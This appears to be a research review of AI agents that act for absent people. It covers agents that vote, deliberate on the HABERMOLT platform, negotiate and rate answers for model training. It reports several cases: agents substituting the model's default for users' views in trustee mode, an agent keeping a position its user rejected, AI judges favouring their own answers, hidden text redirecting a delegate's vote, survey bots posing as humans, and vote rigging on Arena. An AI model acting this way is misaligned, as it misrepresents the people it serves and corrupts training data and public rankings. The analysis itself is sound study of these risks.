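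The data came from a website on which 267 Brazilians compared pairs of policies during the 2022 presidential election. They made 8,719 choices among 67 policies from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on half of the participants and had the models predict the other half's choices from details such as age, education, location and political orientation. The most accurate model, LLaMA-2 7B, was right 76.7% of the time, and the next three were right about 70%.

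A better baseline than chance is the researchers' "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left always choose Lula's policies and people on the right always choose Bolsonaro's. The models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. They were also right in 65–77% of choices between two policies from the same candidate, where the rule makes no prediction, so they had evidently learned more than party loyalty. A harder baseline to beat would be always predicting the policy that was more popular in the training half, because some policies appeal to almost everyone.

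The answers also depended on the order of the two policies. In some cases, a model gave the same answer less than 70% of the time when the researchers swapped them. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may well be more consistent.

A population of agents can give a useful picture of what a group wants even if it is often wrong about individual members. The choices of a random 5% of the 267 participants, about 13 people, explained roughly 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were among the whole group. Adding a model's predicted choices for a fifth of the remaining participants raised this to about 75%.

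### Who gets the inaccurate agents

All six models predicted liberals' choices more accurately than those of conservatives and centrists, and college graduates' choices more accurately than other people's. These gaps remained when the researchers trained the models on equal numbers from each group, so more data from under-represented groups might not be enough to close them.

In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) studied the problem with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the models short profiles of Americans surveyed about the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections and asked how each person had voted. The models were right about 85% of the time, but for some groups their estimates of the Democratic vote share were off by 10 points or more.

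These figures are compatible because wrong votes can either cancel out or add up. If a share m₁ of a group's votes wrongly moves to the Democrats and a share m₂ wrongly moves to the Republicans, then

share of wrong votes = m₁ + m₂, and error in the group's result = |m₁ − m₂|

If 15 votes in a group of 100 people are wrong, accuracy is 85% whichever way the errors go. The group's result is off by only 1 point if eight errors go one way and seven the other, but by 15 points if all 15 go the same way.

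Asking a model the same question several times and taking its most common answer didn't solve this, because repetition removes random mistakes but not consistent ones. Telling the models to be fair didn't help either, and in one case it doubled the error for a group. Groups of voters vote differently, and a fair agent has to reproduce those differences, whereas fairness in hiring often means treating groups alike.

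Leaving information out of the profiles sometimes reduced errors for particular groups. When Qi and colleagues removed gender, the largest error for any gender group fell by 42% with Claude and 22% with Llama. Removing education cut the largest error for any education group by 64% with Claude. But removing race raised the average error for racial groups by more than 40%. The models had probably exaggerated how much gender and education affect votes, while race gave them information they could not get from the rest of the profile. None of these changes lowered overall accuracy.

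The people in this study hadn't trained an agent, and a personal agent would have more information than a few lines about age and ideology. Its errors might be smaller, but an average would still hide them. If 90% of users like warm answers and the rest prefer brisk ones, agents that always vote for warm answers have an average fidelity of 90% but a fidelity of zero for the users who prefer brisk answers. Anyone testing voting agents should therefore report fidelity separately for people with minority tastes, as well as by age, education and politics.

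### AI representatives for small investors

Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose trying personal agents on a real problem, the votes of people who invest through mutual funds. In Vanguard's early pilot of pass-through voting, only 2% of eligible investors took part. Under the proposal, an agent would learn each investor's views through questions and estimate how likely they are to support a given proposal. The fund would then calculate

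support = Σ vᵢpᵢ, with vᵢ = sᵢ / Σ sⱼ

where sᵢ is the amount investor i has put into the fund, vᵢ is their share of its votes, and pᵢ is the agent's estimate.

Fulay and colleagues leave open whether a fund should use the probabilities directly or first round each to a yes or no. If 100 equal investors are each 60% likely to support a proposal, using the probabilities gives it 60% support, while rounding gives it 100%. Rounded votes look like normal ballots but hide how unsure the agents were.

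The paper is a research agenda and reports no accuracy results. It recommends testing agents against investors' actual votes, telling investors about each vote and the reasons for it, and letting them correct the agent. It also calls AI representatives "incorruptible", which is too optimistic given that Hall reversed his own delegate's vote by adding hidden text to a proposal.

However, Fulay and colleagues hope that these agents could eventually go beyond fidelity and vote as investors would if they had the time and knowledge to study each proposal.

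### As the user would vote now, or after reflection

Political theorists have long debated a similar choice for human representatives. A delegate votes as constituents want, while a trustee votes as he or she thinks best for them. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role in 1774, telling the voters of Bristol that a representative owed them his judgement as well as his effort.

There is a good argument for trustees in alignment. The ChatGPT users whose ratings probably encouraged flattery might not have wanted it on reflection. An agent that copied their immediate reactions would also have approved of the flattery, but a trustee that considered what was good for them might have objected.

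The difficulty is that somebody has to work out what the user would think after reflection. *From Delegates to Trustees* shows what can happen when a model does so. In the delegate version, the model predicted how a person with a given profile would vote on a policy. In the trustee version, it estimated how much a yes or a no would benefit that person in the short and long term, then combined the estimates:

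U = α × short-term benefit + (1 − α) × long-term benefit

The agent voted for the option with the higher U, and a lower α gave more weight to the long term. A second trustee version estimated benefits for six five-year periods and discounted the later ones. The table shows how often votes on contested policies, such as immigration and the minimum wage, matched the model default:

| Model | As a delegate | As a trustee focused on the long term |
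|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

The change was uneven. Votes cast on behalf of Republican profiles matched the default 19% of the time under the delegate instruction and 62% under the trustee instruction. For Democratic profiles, the match rate fell from 92% to 86%. Profiles with incomes under $50,000 also moved much further towards the default than those with incomes over $100,000. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

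On questions where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions, the trustee instruction generally moved votes towards the experts' position, although it did not do so for GPT-4o mini. The model default already matched the experts on all these questions, so a simple pull towards the default would produce both this apparent benefit and the bias on contested policies. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the models judged any person's interests well.

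It also used older models and fictional voters, whose biographies GPT-4o had written. Nobody could ask these voters whether they would have changed their minds. A better test would give real people time and balanced information, let them vote again, and compare their new votes with the trustee's predictions.

Asking people whether they approve of the agent's vote would be a weaker test. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), a study of home energy use, reports that people who had helped design their own agents endorsed the agents' views as their own, even where the two were clearly expressed differently. Many had no settled opinions on the subject beforehand. Some of Hall's students similarly felt at times that Claude was doing the thinking for them. To find out whether an agent has predicted its user's view or supplied it, researchers need to record the user's answer before showing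 them the agent's.

### When some people have better agents

Even if every agent had the same instructions, some would run on better models than others. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how such differences affect the people the agents represent. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then traded the employees' belongings for them. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Haiku 4.5 instead. One of the Opus-only markets was real, and its agents agreed 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

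People did better with Opus. They completed about two more deals on average, and Opus sold the same items for $3.64 more than Haiku did, a substantial difference given the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku got $38 for it from the same buyer.

The participants hardly seemed to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With so few people, the survey can't rule out that some of them sensed a disadvantage, but it gives no sign that they could reliably detect it. The participants were volunteers from an AI company, and people with more at stake might have looked harder.

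Other negotiation studies support the finding about performance. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and property between agents on nine models. Against a strong buyer, sellers with weak agents earned 9.5% less on average than sellers with strong agents. Buyers with weak agents paid about 2% more. Weak agents also broke explicit limits more often. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. These models are now old, so the relative gaps are more informative than the exact error rates.

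Better instructions may not make up for a weaker model. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher prices those sellers had asked for. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, found that the model's capability, not how its instructions were structured, determined whether agents accepted contracts that lost money.

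Voting isn't bargaining, and nobody has yet measured how much a stronger model improves a voting agent's fidelity. If it does, unequal agents would give people unequal influence even in a system with one vote each. On a yes-or-no question, an agent with fidelity f adds on average

f − (1 − f) = 2f − 1

votes to its user's side. An agent that is right 90% of the time is worth 0.8 of a vote to its user. One that is right 62% of the time, like the average agent in the Stanford class, is worth 0.24, less than a third as much. Conservatives and people without a degree, whose choices the Brazilian models predicted less accurately, would lose influence in this way even if everyone used the same model.

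Such a loss would be harder to notice than a bad sale. Participants in Project Deal could look at a bicycle and the price their agent got for it. Someone whose agent rates chatbot answers would have to rate a sample of the same answers themselves to learn how often the agent was wrong.

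## A public platform where agents deliberate for absent users

HABERMOLT is a public website where AI agents debate political, social and ethical questions for real people. Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built it during a 2026 research fellowship, and by late May it had 159 agents, 140 debates and 2,404 opinions. Laboratory trials measure what agents do while researchers are checking them, whereas HABERMOLT's users can check their own agents but don't have to. Although the agents don't rate a chatbot's answers, they act for people who are mostly absent, as voting agents in an alignment process would.

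### From an interview to an opinion

A new user starts by chatting with an agent. Its instructions are to ask one question at a time, keep the conversation natural and save anything meaningful the user says about their values to its memory. This memory is a free-text document that the agent uses in every debate and that the user can edit.

The user also sets a schedule for the agent, which the platform calls a heartbeat. At each heartbeat, the agent looks through the open debates and joins those where it thinks it knows the user well enough. It then writes an opinion of two to four sentences from its memory, without the user having to know that the debate exists. If the memory gives no clear signal, the agent is supposed to say that it has no clear position.

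Users can also send their agent to a particular debate, and it interviews them about the topic first. Some people connect an agent they run themselves, using software called OpenClaw.

An agent that interviews its user can influence the view it is meant to record. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys give the example of a debate on banning social media for under-15s. A parent may lean towards a ban if the agent asks about children's mental health, but against it if asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

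### How the agents choose a statement

Agents can read all the opinions in a debate and propose statements that the group might support. Every agent then ranks the statements, and the platform picks a winner by the Schulze method, a voting rule Markus Schulze proposed in 1997. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) reports that more than 200 organisations use it. Germany's Pirate Party adopted it in May 2010, the same month as LiquidFeedback.

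The method compares options two at a time, and an option that beats all the others wins. Sometimes no option does, because the majority preferences form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Suppose 100 agents rank three statements about under-15s on social media: ban them, require their parents' consent, or leave the decision to families.

| Agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
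|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Ban | Consent | Families decide |
| 35 | Consent | Families decide | Ban |
| 25 | Families decide | Ban | Consent |

Each of the three statements loses to one of the others. The ban beats consent by 65 to 35, consent beats "families decide" by 75 to 25, and "families decide" beats the ban by 60 to 40.

The Schulze method breaks the circle by also counting indirect wins. A chain of wins is as strong as its weakest link, as *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) explains. The ban beats "families decide" indirectly, through consent, with a strength of

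min(65, 75) = 65

In the other direction, "families decide" beats the ban with a strength of only 60, so the ban ranks higher. The ban also ranks above consent, because its strength against consent is 65, while consent's strength against the ban is min(75, 60) = 60. The ban therefore wins.

The method suits a platform where any agent can add statements, because adding near-copies of a statement neither helps nor harms it. This property, which Schulze calls independence of clones, assumes that voters rank the copies next to each other. HABERMOLT doesn't always satisfy that condition, because the platform inserts each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking, where it stays until an agent moves it.

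This starting position can decide the result, although Low and colleagues call it unbiased. Suppose a fourth statement is added to the example and the platform puts it second in all 100 rankings. It then loses only to each agent's first choice, so it beats the ban by 60 to 40, consent by 65 to 35 and "families decide" by 75 to 25. It wins although no agent has considered it. If the platform put it third, it would lose to all three. Agents can correct such placements at a later heartbeat, but Low and colleagues found only one ranking per agent in each debate. Unless new rankings overwrite old ones, this means agents seldom reconsidered.

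### Opinions that sound alike

To find out how much the agents converged, Low and colleagues measured the similarity between opinions in the same debate. Software turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two lists, a and b, is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

This equals 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction, and is lower for texts that have less in common.

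| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, on the platform | 0.745 | 766 |
| Hosted elsewhere by the user | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In the most extreme debate, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote from memory began with "Technical safety governance is". Nearly all of the agents had what Low and colleagues call a substantial memory of their user, but the threshold was only 200 characters, or two to three sentences.

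The platform instructs agents to open with a clear claim and avoid phrases such as "on the other hand", which may explain some of the resemblance. However, agents hosted elsewhere could follow other instructions, and their opinions were just as similar. Low and colleagues suspect that language models in general converge on these topics. That is plausible, but they only presume that the outside agents ran on a wider range of models.

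Agents with longer memories didn't write more distinctive opinions. If anything, their opinions were slightly more typical, with a correlation of +0.15 between memory length and similarity to the other agents' opinions. But length is a crude measure. An agent may have several pages about its user's politics and nothing about the question under debate, in which case it falls back on its model's default. An interview on the topic provides the missing information.

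The evidence that interviews help is weak because it rests on 33 opinions and users chose whether to be interviewed. Those with strong or unusual views may have been more willing, and their opinions would have differed more even without interviews. Low and colleagues argue that differences between users can't explain the whole gap, but this is hard to establish without random assignment.

Similar opinions can also be accurate, because faithful agents will agree if most of their users do. A better test would have users write down their own views first, then interview a random half of them before their agents contribute. If the uninterviewed users' agents wrote opinions that were more alike than those users' own views, that would be herding, and the opinions would carry less information than the same number of independent ones.

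#### Quick agreement in a larger experiment

Agents also converged in an experiment at Google DeepMind. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had agents represent simulated people in 1,000 discussions about rules for groups of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. Of the 1,000 resulting policies, 916 required human approval for some kinds of action.

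Each simulated person had named the one rule they most wanted. They found it in their own group's policy 90% of the time, and in the policy of a group they had no part in 69% of the time. Much of the apparent success would therefore have happened without their agent. A language model generated the simulated people, so they may have agreed with each other more than real people would.

The agents made more of a difference when they had to divide a fixed budget among four priorities. In a version with only Google's Gemini models, the group's budget matched a represented person's preferred budget by 75% on average, compared with 69% for groups that person wasn't in. People gained influence by telling their agents to write longer messages or be less cooperative. A user who knew this could get more than an equal say without a better argument.

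### Agents that choose what is popular

Personalisation can make an agent's choices less generic. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) tested this by simulating agents' choices for 1,000 real American Facebook users. The researchers repeatedly asked GPT-4o to choose between two pages that a person already followed. The generic agent received no information about the person, while the personalised agent received their age and gender, ten other pages they followed, and a summary of their posts. Because each person had chosen both pages, the researchers compared the agents' choices with a random pick from each pair.

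Both agents favoured popular pages, which made their choices less distinctive. Distinctiveness fell by 0.21 standard deviations with the generic agent and by 0.08 with the personalised one. But the personalised agent's choices covered a narrower range of topics than the generic agent's choices or the random picks.

In a second study, 348 people chose films, books and podcasts from lists of 150, and agents running on GPT-5 mini chose from the same lists. The generic agent again preferred popular titles, this time by a much larger margin. But most versions of the personalised agent chose less popular titles than the people did. One version, which had a summary of each person's ChatGPT history, also chose titles that were more alike in content than the person's own choices.

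Agents that made more distinctive choices didn't necessarily represent their users more faithfully. People with unusual tastes were generally no more likely than others to have agents that made unusual choices. The main exception was when agents had seen the person's own choices in the same category, such as films. This fits the idea that an agent needs information about the question at hand, which a HABERMOLT agent gets from an interview on the topic.

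The study is only indirect evidence about herding, because it measured how popular the agents' choices were in the outside world, not how often the agents agreed with one another. A thousand agents that all picked the same obscure film would have scored as highly distinctive. To detect herding among voting agents, researchers would need to check whether the agents' choices overlap more than their users' choices do.

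### AI judges of what represents people

Low and colleagues used AI judges, not users, to score how representative HABERMOLT's winning statements were. In ten debates, two language models read each agent's memory and opinion, then chose between the winning statement and one that a single model had written from all the opinions. The researchers counted only verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the statements. The judges also rated from 1 to 5 how close each statement was to a usable policy.

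| Source of the statement | Preferred as more representative (GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5) | Usable as policy, out of 5 (same judges) |
|---|---|---|
| HABERMOLT's Schulze winner | 62%, 93% | 2.2, 1.5 |
| Same rankings, Bradley–Terry formula | 57%, 88% | 2.3, 1.6 |
| One model, told to be specific | 26%, 87% | 3.9, 2.9 |
| One model, basic instructions | 50%, 50% by definition | 1.8, 1.4 |

HABERMOLT's winner was judged the most representative of the ten methods tested, but the judges disagreed widely about the specific statements. GPT-5.4 mini preferred them in only 26% of its consistent verdicts, compared with 87% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Counting the agents' rankings with the formula behind most reward models made little difference, so the Schulze method doesn't explain the result.

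The test is also partly circular. If an agent's opinion already reflects its model's default, a statement close to that default will look representative to a judge who reads the opinion. The scores therefore can't measure whether users themselves disagree with the statement.

Low and Duys themselves compare the process to a popularity contest, which favours bland statements that nobody objects to. The low ratings for usable policy fit that comparison. A rating of 2 means that a statement names a kind of action but not who should take it.

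### Corrections that few users make

HABERMOLT lets users edit their agent's memory, opinions, rankings and statements at any time. Once a week, it emails them about one of their agent's recent actions. A language model compares each unreviewed action with the stored memory, and the email features the one most likely to misrepresent the user. This comparison can catch an agent that departs from its memory, but not one that follows an inaccurate memory.

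Only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent on the platform ever revised one. Low and Duys think people have little reason to check when a debate won't change anything. They warn that an agent whose user never returns comes to reflect the company that built its model.

In the few recorded complaints, some users softened claims that their agents had made too strong, for example by changing "essential" infrastructure to "supporting" infrastructure or "always" to "generally". Others added a second position that the agent had left out, and one asked for simpler language. The platform instructs agents not to hedge or present both sides, which may have caused some of these errors. Low and colleagues wrote these instructions to avoid balanced summaries that hid the user's view, but some users held qualified views.

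Users abandoned 3 of their 12 attempts to get the agent to correct an opinion. In one, a user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the point but still argued for a world government.

Even a successful correction usually updates only the agent's memory, which affects future debates but not what the agent has already said elsewhere. If an agent has repeated the same mistake in 20 debates and its user corrects it in one, the other 19 opinions stay as they were unless the user finds and edits each one. Undoing a mistake therefore takes more work as the agent joins more debates.

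### Whether silence means satisfaction

The other 83 users may have been happy with what their agents wrote. They may also never have looked. The share of users who make a correction is roughly

r = m × v × d

where m is the share whose agent misrepresented them, v is the share of those who look, and d is the share of those who notice the error and correct it. HABERMOLT's r is about 9%. That would result if agents misrepresented 10% of users, all of whom looked and 90% of whom made a correction. It would also result if agents misrepresented 90% of users, but only 20% of them looked and half of those made a correction.

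Some evidence suggests that people are satisfied with how agents represent them. Anthis and colleagues also had agents represent 746 real people in discussions of AI policy. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately and had said nothing they wouldn't have said. But these agents had just interviewed them on the topic, which most of HABERMOLT's agents had not done. Participants were also less satisfied with being represented (6.9 out of 10) than with joining the discussion themselves (7.6), and one felt that their agent had been "steamrolled".

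People who do check an agent's work can still miss its errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes made mistakes the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants failed to fix 43 of 71 such mistakes, and in 34 of those 43 cases they were highly confident in their solution. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that a redesigned review screen made people faster and more confident when looking for agents' errors, but not meaningfully more accurate.

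Opinions are harder to check than code, because an agent can change what its user thinks. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with an AI agent. At each decision, the agent favoured one of two defensible options, picked by coin flip. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, yet more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Similarly, a HABERMOLT user who reads and approves an opinion might be adopting a view they didn't hold before.

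The platform could collect the missing data. It could check its logs to see which users had opened the page with their agent's opinions. It could ask users for their own view on a random sample of past debates before showing them what their agent wrote. With users' consent, it could also plant a few wrong opinions and count how many of the users who saw them corrected them. If 30% of users had looked and 60% of planted errors were corrected when seen, m would be about 0.09 / (0.3 × 0.6), or half of all users. That estimate assumes that misrepresented users look as often as everyone else and that real errors are as easy to notice as planted ones.

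## Votes that train AI models

Developers train models on preference votes, so an agent's mistaken vote can spread further than an uncorrected mistake in its opinion on HABERMOLT, which stays on the website. Even agents that are usually right can reverse what a model learns.

### How a shared default reverses a vote

Suppose 100 users compare two answers, and 45 prefer A while 55 prefer B. Each user's agent follows the user's preference 80% of the time. Otherwise it knows too little about the user and picks the model's default, A.

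The 45 users who prefer A all get the vote they want, because the default is also A. Of the 55 who prefer B, 11 (20%) have agents that vote for A. A therefore wins 56 to 44, even though 89 of the 100 agents vote as their users would have.

| Who votes | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes that match the user | A's lead in reward score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The users | 45 | 55 | 100% | −0.20 |
| Agents whose errors all favour A | 56 | 44 | 89% | +0.24 |
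| Agents whose errors fall on both sides | 46 | 54 | 89% | −0.16 |

In the last row, every agent has an 11% chance of voting against its user's preference, whichever answer the user prefers. Both sets of agents have 89% fidelity, but the winner changes only when the errors favor the same answer. A developer who checked only fidelity would see little to worry about, since 89% is far better than the 62% that agents achieved in the Stanford class.

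The result can flip even if many users still vote for themselves. If a share a of users prefers A, a share d delegates, and agents fall back on the default with probability u, then A's share of the votes is

a + d × u × (1 − a)

In the example this is 0.45 + 0.11d, which passes one half once about 45% of users delegate. If the users were split 48 to 52, only 19% would have to delegate.

Training can turn a small score lead, such as 0.24, into a large difference in how often the model gives each answer. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the model's starting behaviour. Ideal training multiplies the model's original odds of giving A rather than B by e^(g/β), where g is A's score lead and β is the strength of the penalty. If β = 0.1 and the model is equally likely to give either answer at first, it gives B 88% of the time after training on the users' own votes, but A 92% of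 the time after training on the agents' votes.

Real training only approximates this, and a stronger penalty would make the change smaller. But a shared default affects more than one comparison. If agents default to the longer answer in thousands of comparisons, the reward model can learn that longer answers are better in general, a pattern that scattered errors would not contain.

### The loop between agents and the models they judge

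Users would probably switch their agents to newer models as developers released them. If developers trained those models on the agents' votes, each round of voting would help determine how agents voted by default in the next.

Let q be the chance that the agents' current model picks A when it falls back on its default. In the example above, q was 1. If all users delegate, A's share of the votes is

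0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × q = 0.36 + 0.2q

A therefore wins whenever q is above 0.7. If each round of training starts from the previous model, a lean towards A of more than 70% grows every round, and a weaker one shrinks until it is gone. With the same penalty as before, a model that starts at 75% reaches 82%, then 92%, then 99%, while one that starts at 65% falls to 55% and then to 28%. In both cases 55 of the 100 users prefer B throughout, so the different outcomes come from the first model's lean and not from what users want.

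Developers can prevent this by starting every round from the same original model, one with no preference between A and B. Even agents that always default to A then lose their influence, and by the fifth round the model gives B more often.

Researchers worry about a related problem called model collapse, in which models that learn from other models' output gradually lose information about the original human data. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) describes a loop in which AI advice shapes what people do, and later models learn from their behaviour. Developers can filter out machine-written text or keep older data, but neither removes AI's influence on people's behaviour.

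Voting agents would combine the two problems. An agent would vote under a real person's name, and that person may have come to share the agent's view. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno stress that nobody yet knows how widely people delegate decisions in this strong sense. They also expect personalised systems and a wider range of models to reduce the resulting sameness.

The loop has one further requirement. A model that tends to write answers like A must also tend to prefer them when it judges.

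### AI judges and their own answers

Researchers call a judge's tendency to favour its own output self-preference. It is hard to measure, because a good model may rank its own answers first simply because they are the best. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, dealt with this by holding the answer fixed and changing the judge. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family answered 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model had written them. For each answer,

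self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even the two Qwen models, whose answers came last overall, favoured their own. Claude Opus 5's gap was 0.97 places, close to the largest it could have had, because the other judges already ranked its answers about second.

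*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) recounts a 2024 finding that models better at recognising their own output also favoured it more. The newer results suggest that explicit recognition matters less than a familiar style. When Ansari and colleagues told the judges who had written each answer, self-preference fell by about 8%, so hiding the names does little to prevent it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that authorship labels can bias a judge in either direction in other settings.

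AI judges also favour answers from models in their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of older open models, none of which judged its own answers. An answer got 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. The effect didn't shrink when the researchers accounted for which answer people had preferred. Text from the same family was about twice as predictable to the judge, and adjusting for this reduced the effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues treat this as an association, not proof that familiarity causes the bias.

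A lift of 6.7 points would take answer A from 45% to about 52% in the worked example. It is uncertain whether the lift would carry over to voting agents, because these judges had no user to represent. An agent with good notes on its user's tastes can draw on them, but without such notes it is in much the same position as the judges.

Neither study can detect a preference that all the models share, because each compares the models only with one another. Length may be one such preference. In the medical study, an answer twice as long tended to rank about 1.3 places higher. Physicians hadn't finished reviewing the answers, so it's unclear whether the longer ones deserved the higher rank. Detecting a shared preference requires comparing the agents' votes with votes that people cast themselves.

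### Machine-made answers in human data

Some data that researchers collected as human already contained AI-generated answers. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of workers given a summarising task on Amazon Mechanical Turk had used a language model, based on their keystrokes and a program that detects synthetic text. The share may be lower for tasks that only require a click, since using a chatbot saves less effort on them.

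Workers had good reason to hand over labelling tasks too. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, found that ChatGPT sorted tweets and news articles about 25 percentage points more accurately than crowd workers, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost. A worker paid per item could work faster and make fewer mistakes by having a model label the items.

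*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that answers online surveys while posing as a person. The agent evaded detection 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. Euronews' *AI poses ‘existential threat’ to polling, mimicking human responses almost perfectly* (2025) quotes the study's warning that such agents can also be "trivially programmed to systematically bias" survey results.

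This shows what an agent can do, but not how many are in use. In a reply, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others overstate their case and confuse distinct risks. The journal that had published Westwood's study rejected the reply. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a separate study whose answer to that question is "not yet". The reply and this study each had at least one author employed by Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants and so has an interest in a reassuring answer. An outside researcher nonetheless called the study rigorous.

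For now, people may be a larger source of bad data than bots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a global trade in filling out surveys for money, in which respondents who look like bots turn out to be people who barely speak the survey's language.

These findings offer limited reassurance about alignment processes. Survey companies look for fake or dishonest participants, but a user whose agent rates chatbot answers is a real person with a genuine account and would pass an identity check.

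### Mass voting on public leaderboards

Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, is the best-studied target for organised voting. Visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, and the site uses their votes to rank models publicly, with the same Bradley–Terry formula that most reward models use. When developers test unreleased models on Arena, the site also shares the conversations with them to help them improve the models.

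*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated an attack on the ranking. Without protection against bots, roughly a thousand dishonest votes were enough to change it. The attacker has to recognise the target model's answers, which the researchers' software could do more than 95% of the time. Raising one model from fifth place to first took about 3,100 votes but some 206,000 prompts, because the model appeared in few comparisons.

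At the time, Arena knew of no real attempt. It already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote, and checks for malicious users, and it was adding logins and another test to tell people from bots. These measures make an attack considerably harder.

Statistical filters seem less effective on their own. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tried discarding votes that contradicted the models' past win rates, but its strongest attacks still raised a model by more than six places. Such a filter would also discard honest votes from people with unusual tastes.

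Very few votes can change the result of a close race. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) found that reversing three well-chosen votes out of 57,477 changed which model came first. Random changes barely affected the overall ranking. As in the worked example, the direction of the errors mattered more than their number. Changing an order by more than the statistical margin of error took about 13 times as many votes on average, so part of this fragility reflects near ties.

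Outsiders may have a financial motive to interfere. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target?* points to a betting market that will pay out based on which company leads Arena's text ranking at the end of 2026. Castle has a commercial interest in the threat, and its article doesn't show that anyone has rigged the ranking.

Developers can also gain votes by tuning a model to appeal to voters. In 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 tuned this way, and it ranked second. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style that voters had seen. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a developer that wants an early listing to confirm in writing that the test model is identical to the one it will release. Arena also publishes its ranking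 code and part of its data so that outsiders can check the results.

#### Correcting a bias that voters share

Arena has corrected shared biases in its voters as well. In one kind of comparison, voters tended to prefer the model on the left. Models also gained an advantage if they came from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the site added a term for each bias in May. With one such term, the formula becomes

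P(A ≻ B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + γx)

where x marks whether the bias applies to a comparison, and in whose favour, and γ is its estimated size. The correction for position works because a model appears sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. An agent's default is harder to separate from its user's taste, because it favours the same kind of answer every time. A developer would need to know which votes came from agents, and would need enough direct votes to compare them with.

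Arena's other defences mainly target fake accounts and abnormal behaviour. Agents that share the same default could pass them all, because each agent would belong to a different person and vote at a normal rate.

### Feedback that drives models apart

Shared defaults make votes more alike, but feedback can push models apart if different groups use different models. In an experiment with 1,884 Americans, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026, *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*).

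To test how such sorting could affect models, the researchers trained two copies of each of three open models, one on simulated feedback from an audience that was 90% Democratic and the other on simulated feedback from an audience that was 90% Republican. They asked both copies 160 new survey questions on which the parties differ. The two copies gave different answers to 12% to 41% of the questions, depending on the model. They ran each experiment five times, and every time the copy trained on mostly Democratic feedback gave more Democratic answers, on average, than the copy trained on mostly Republican feedback.

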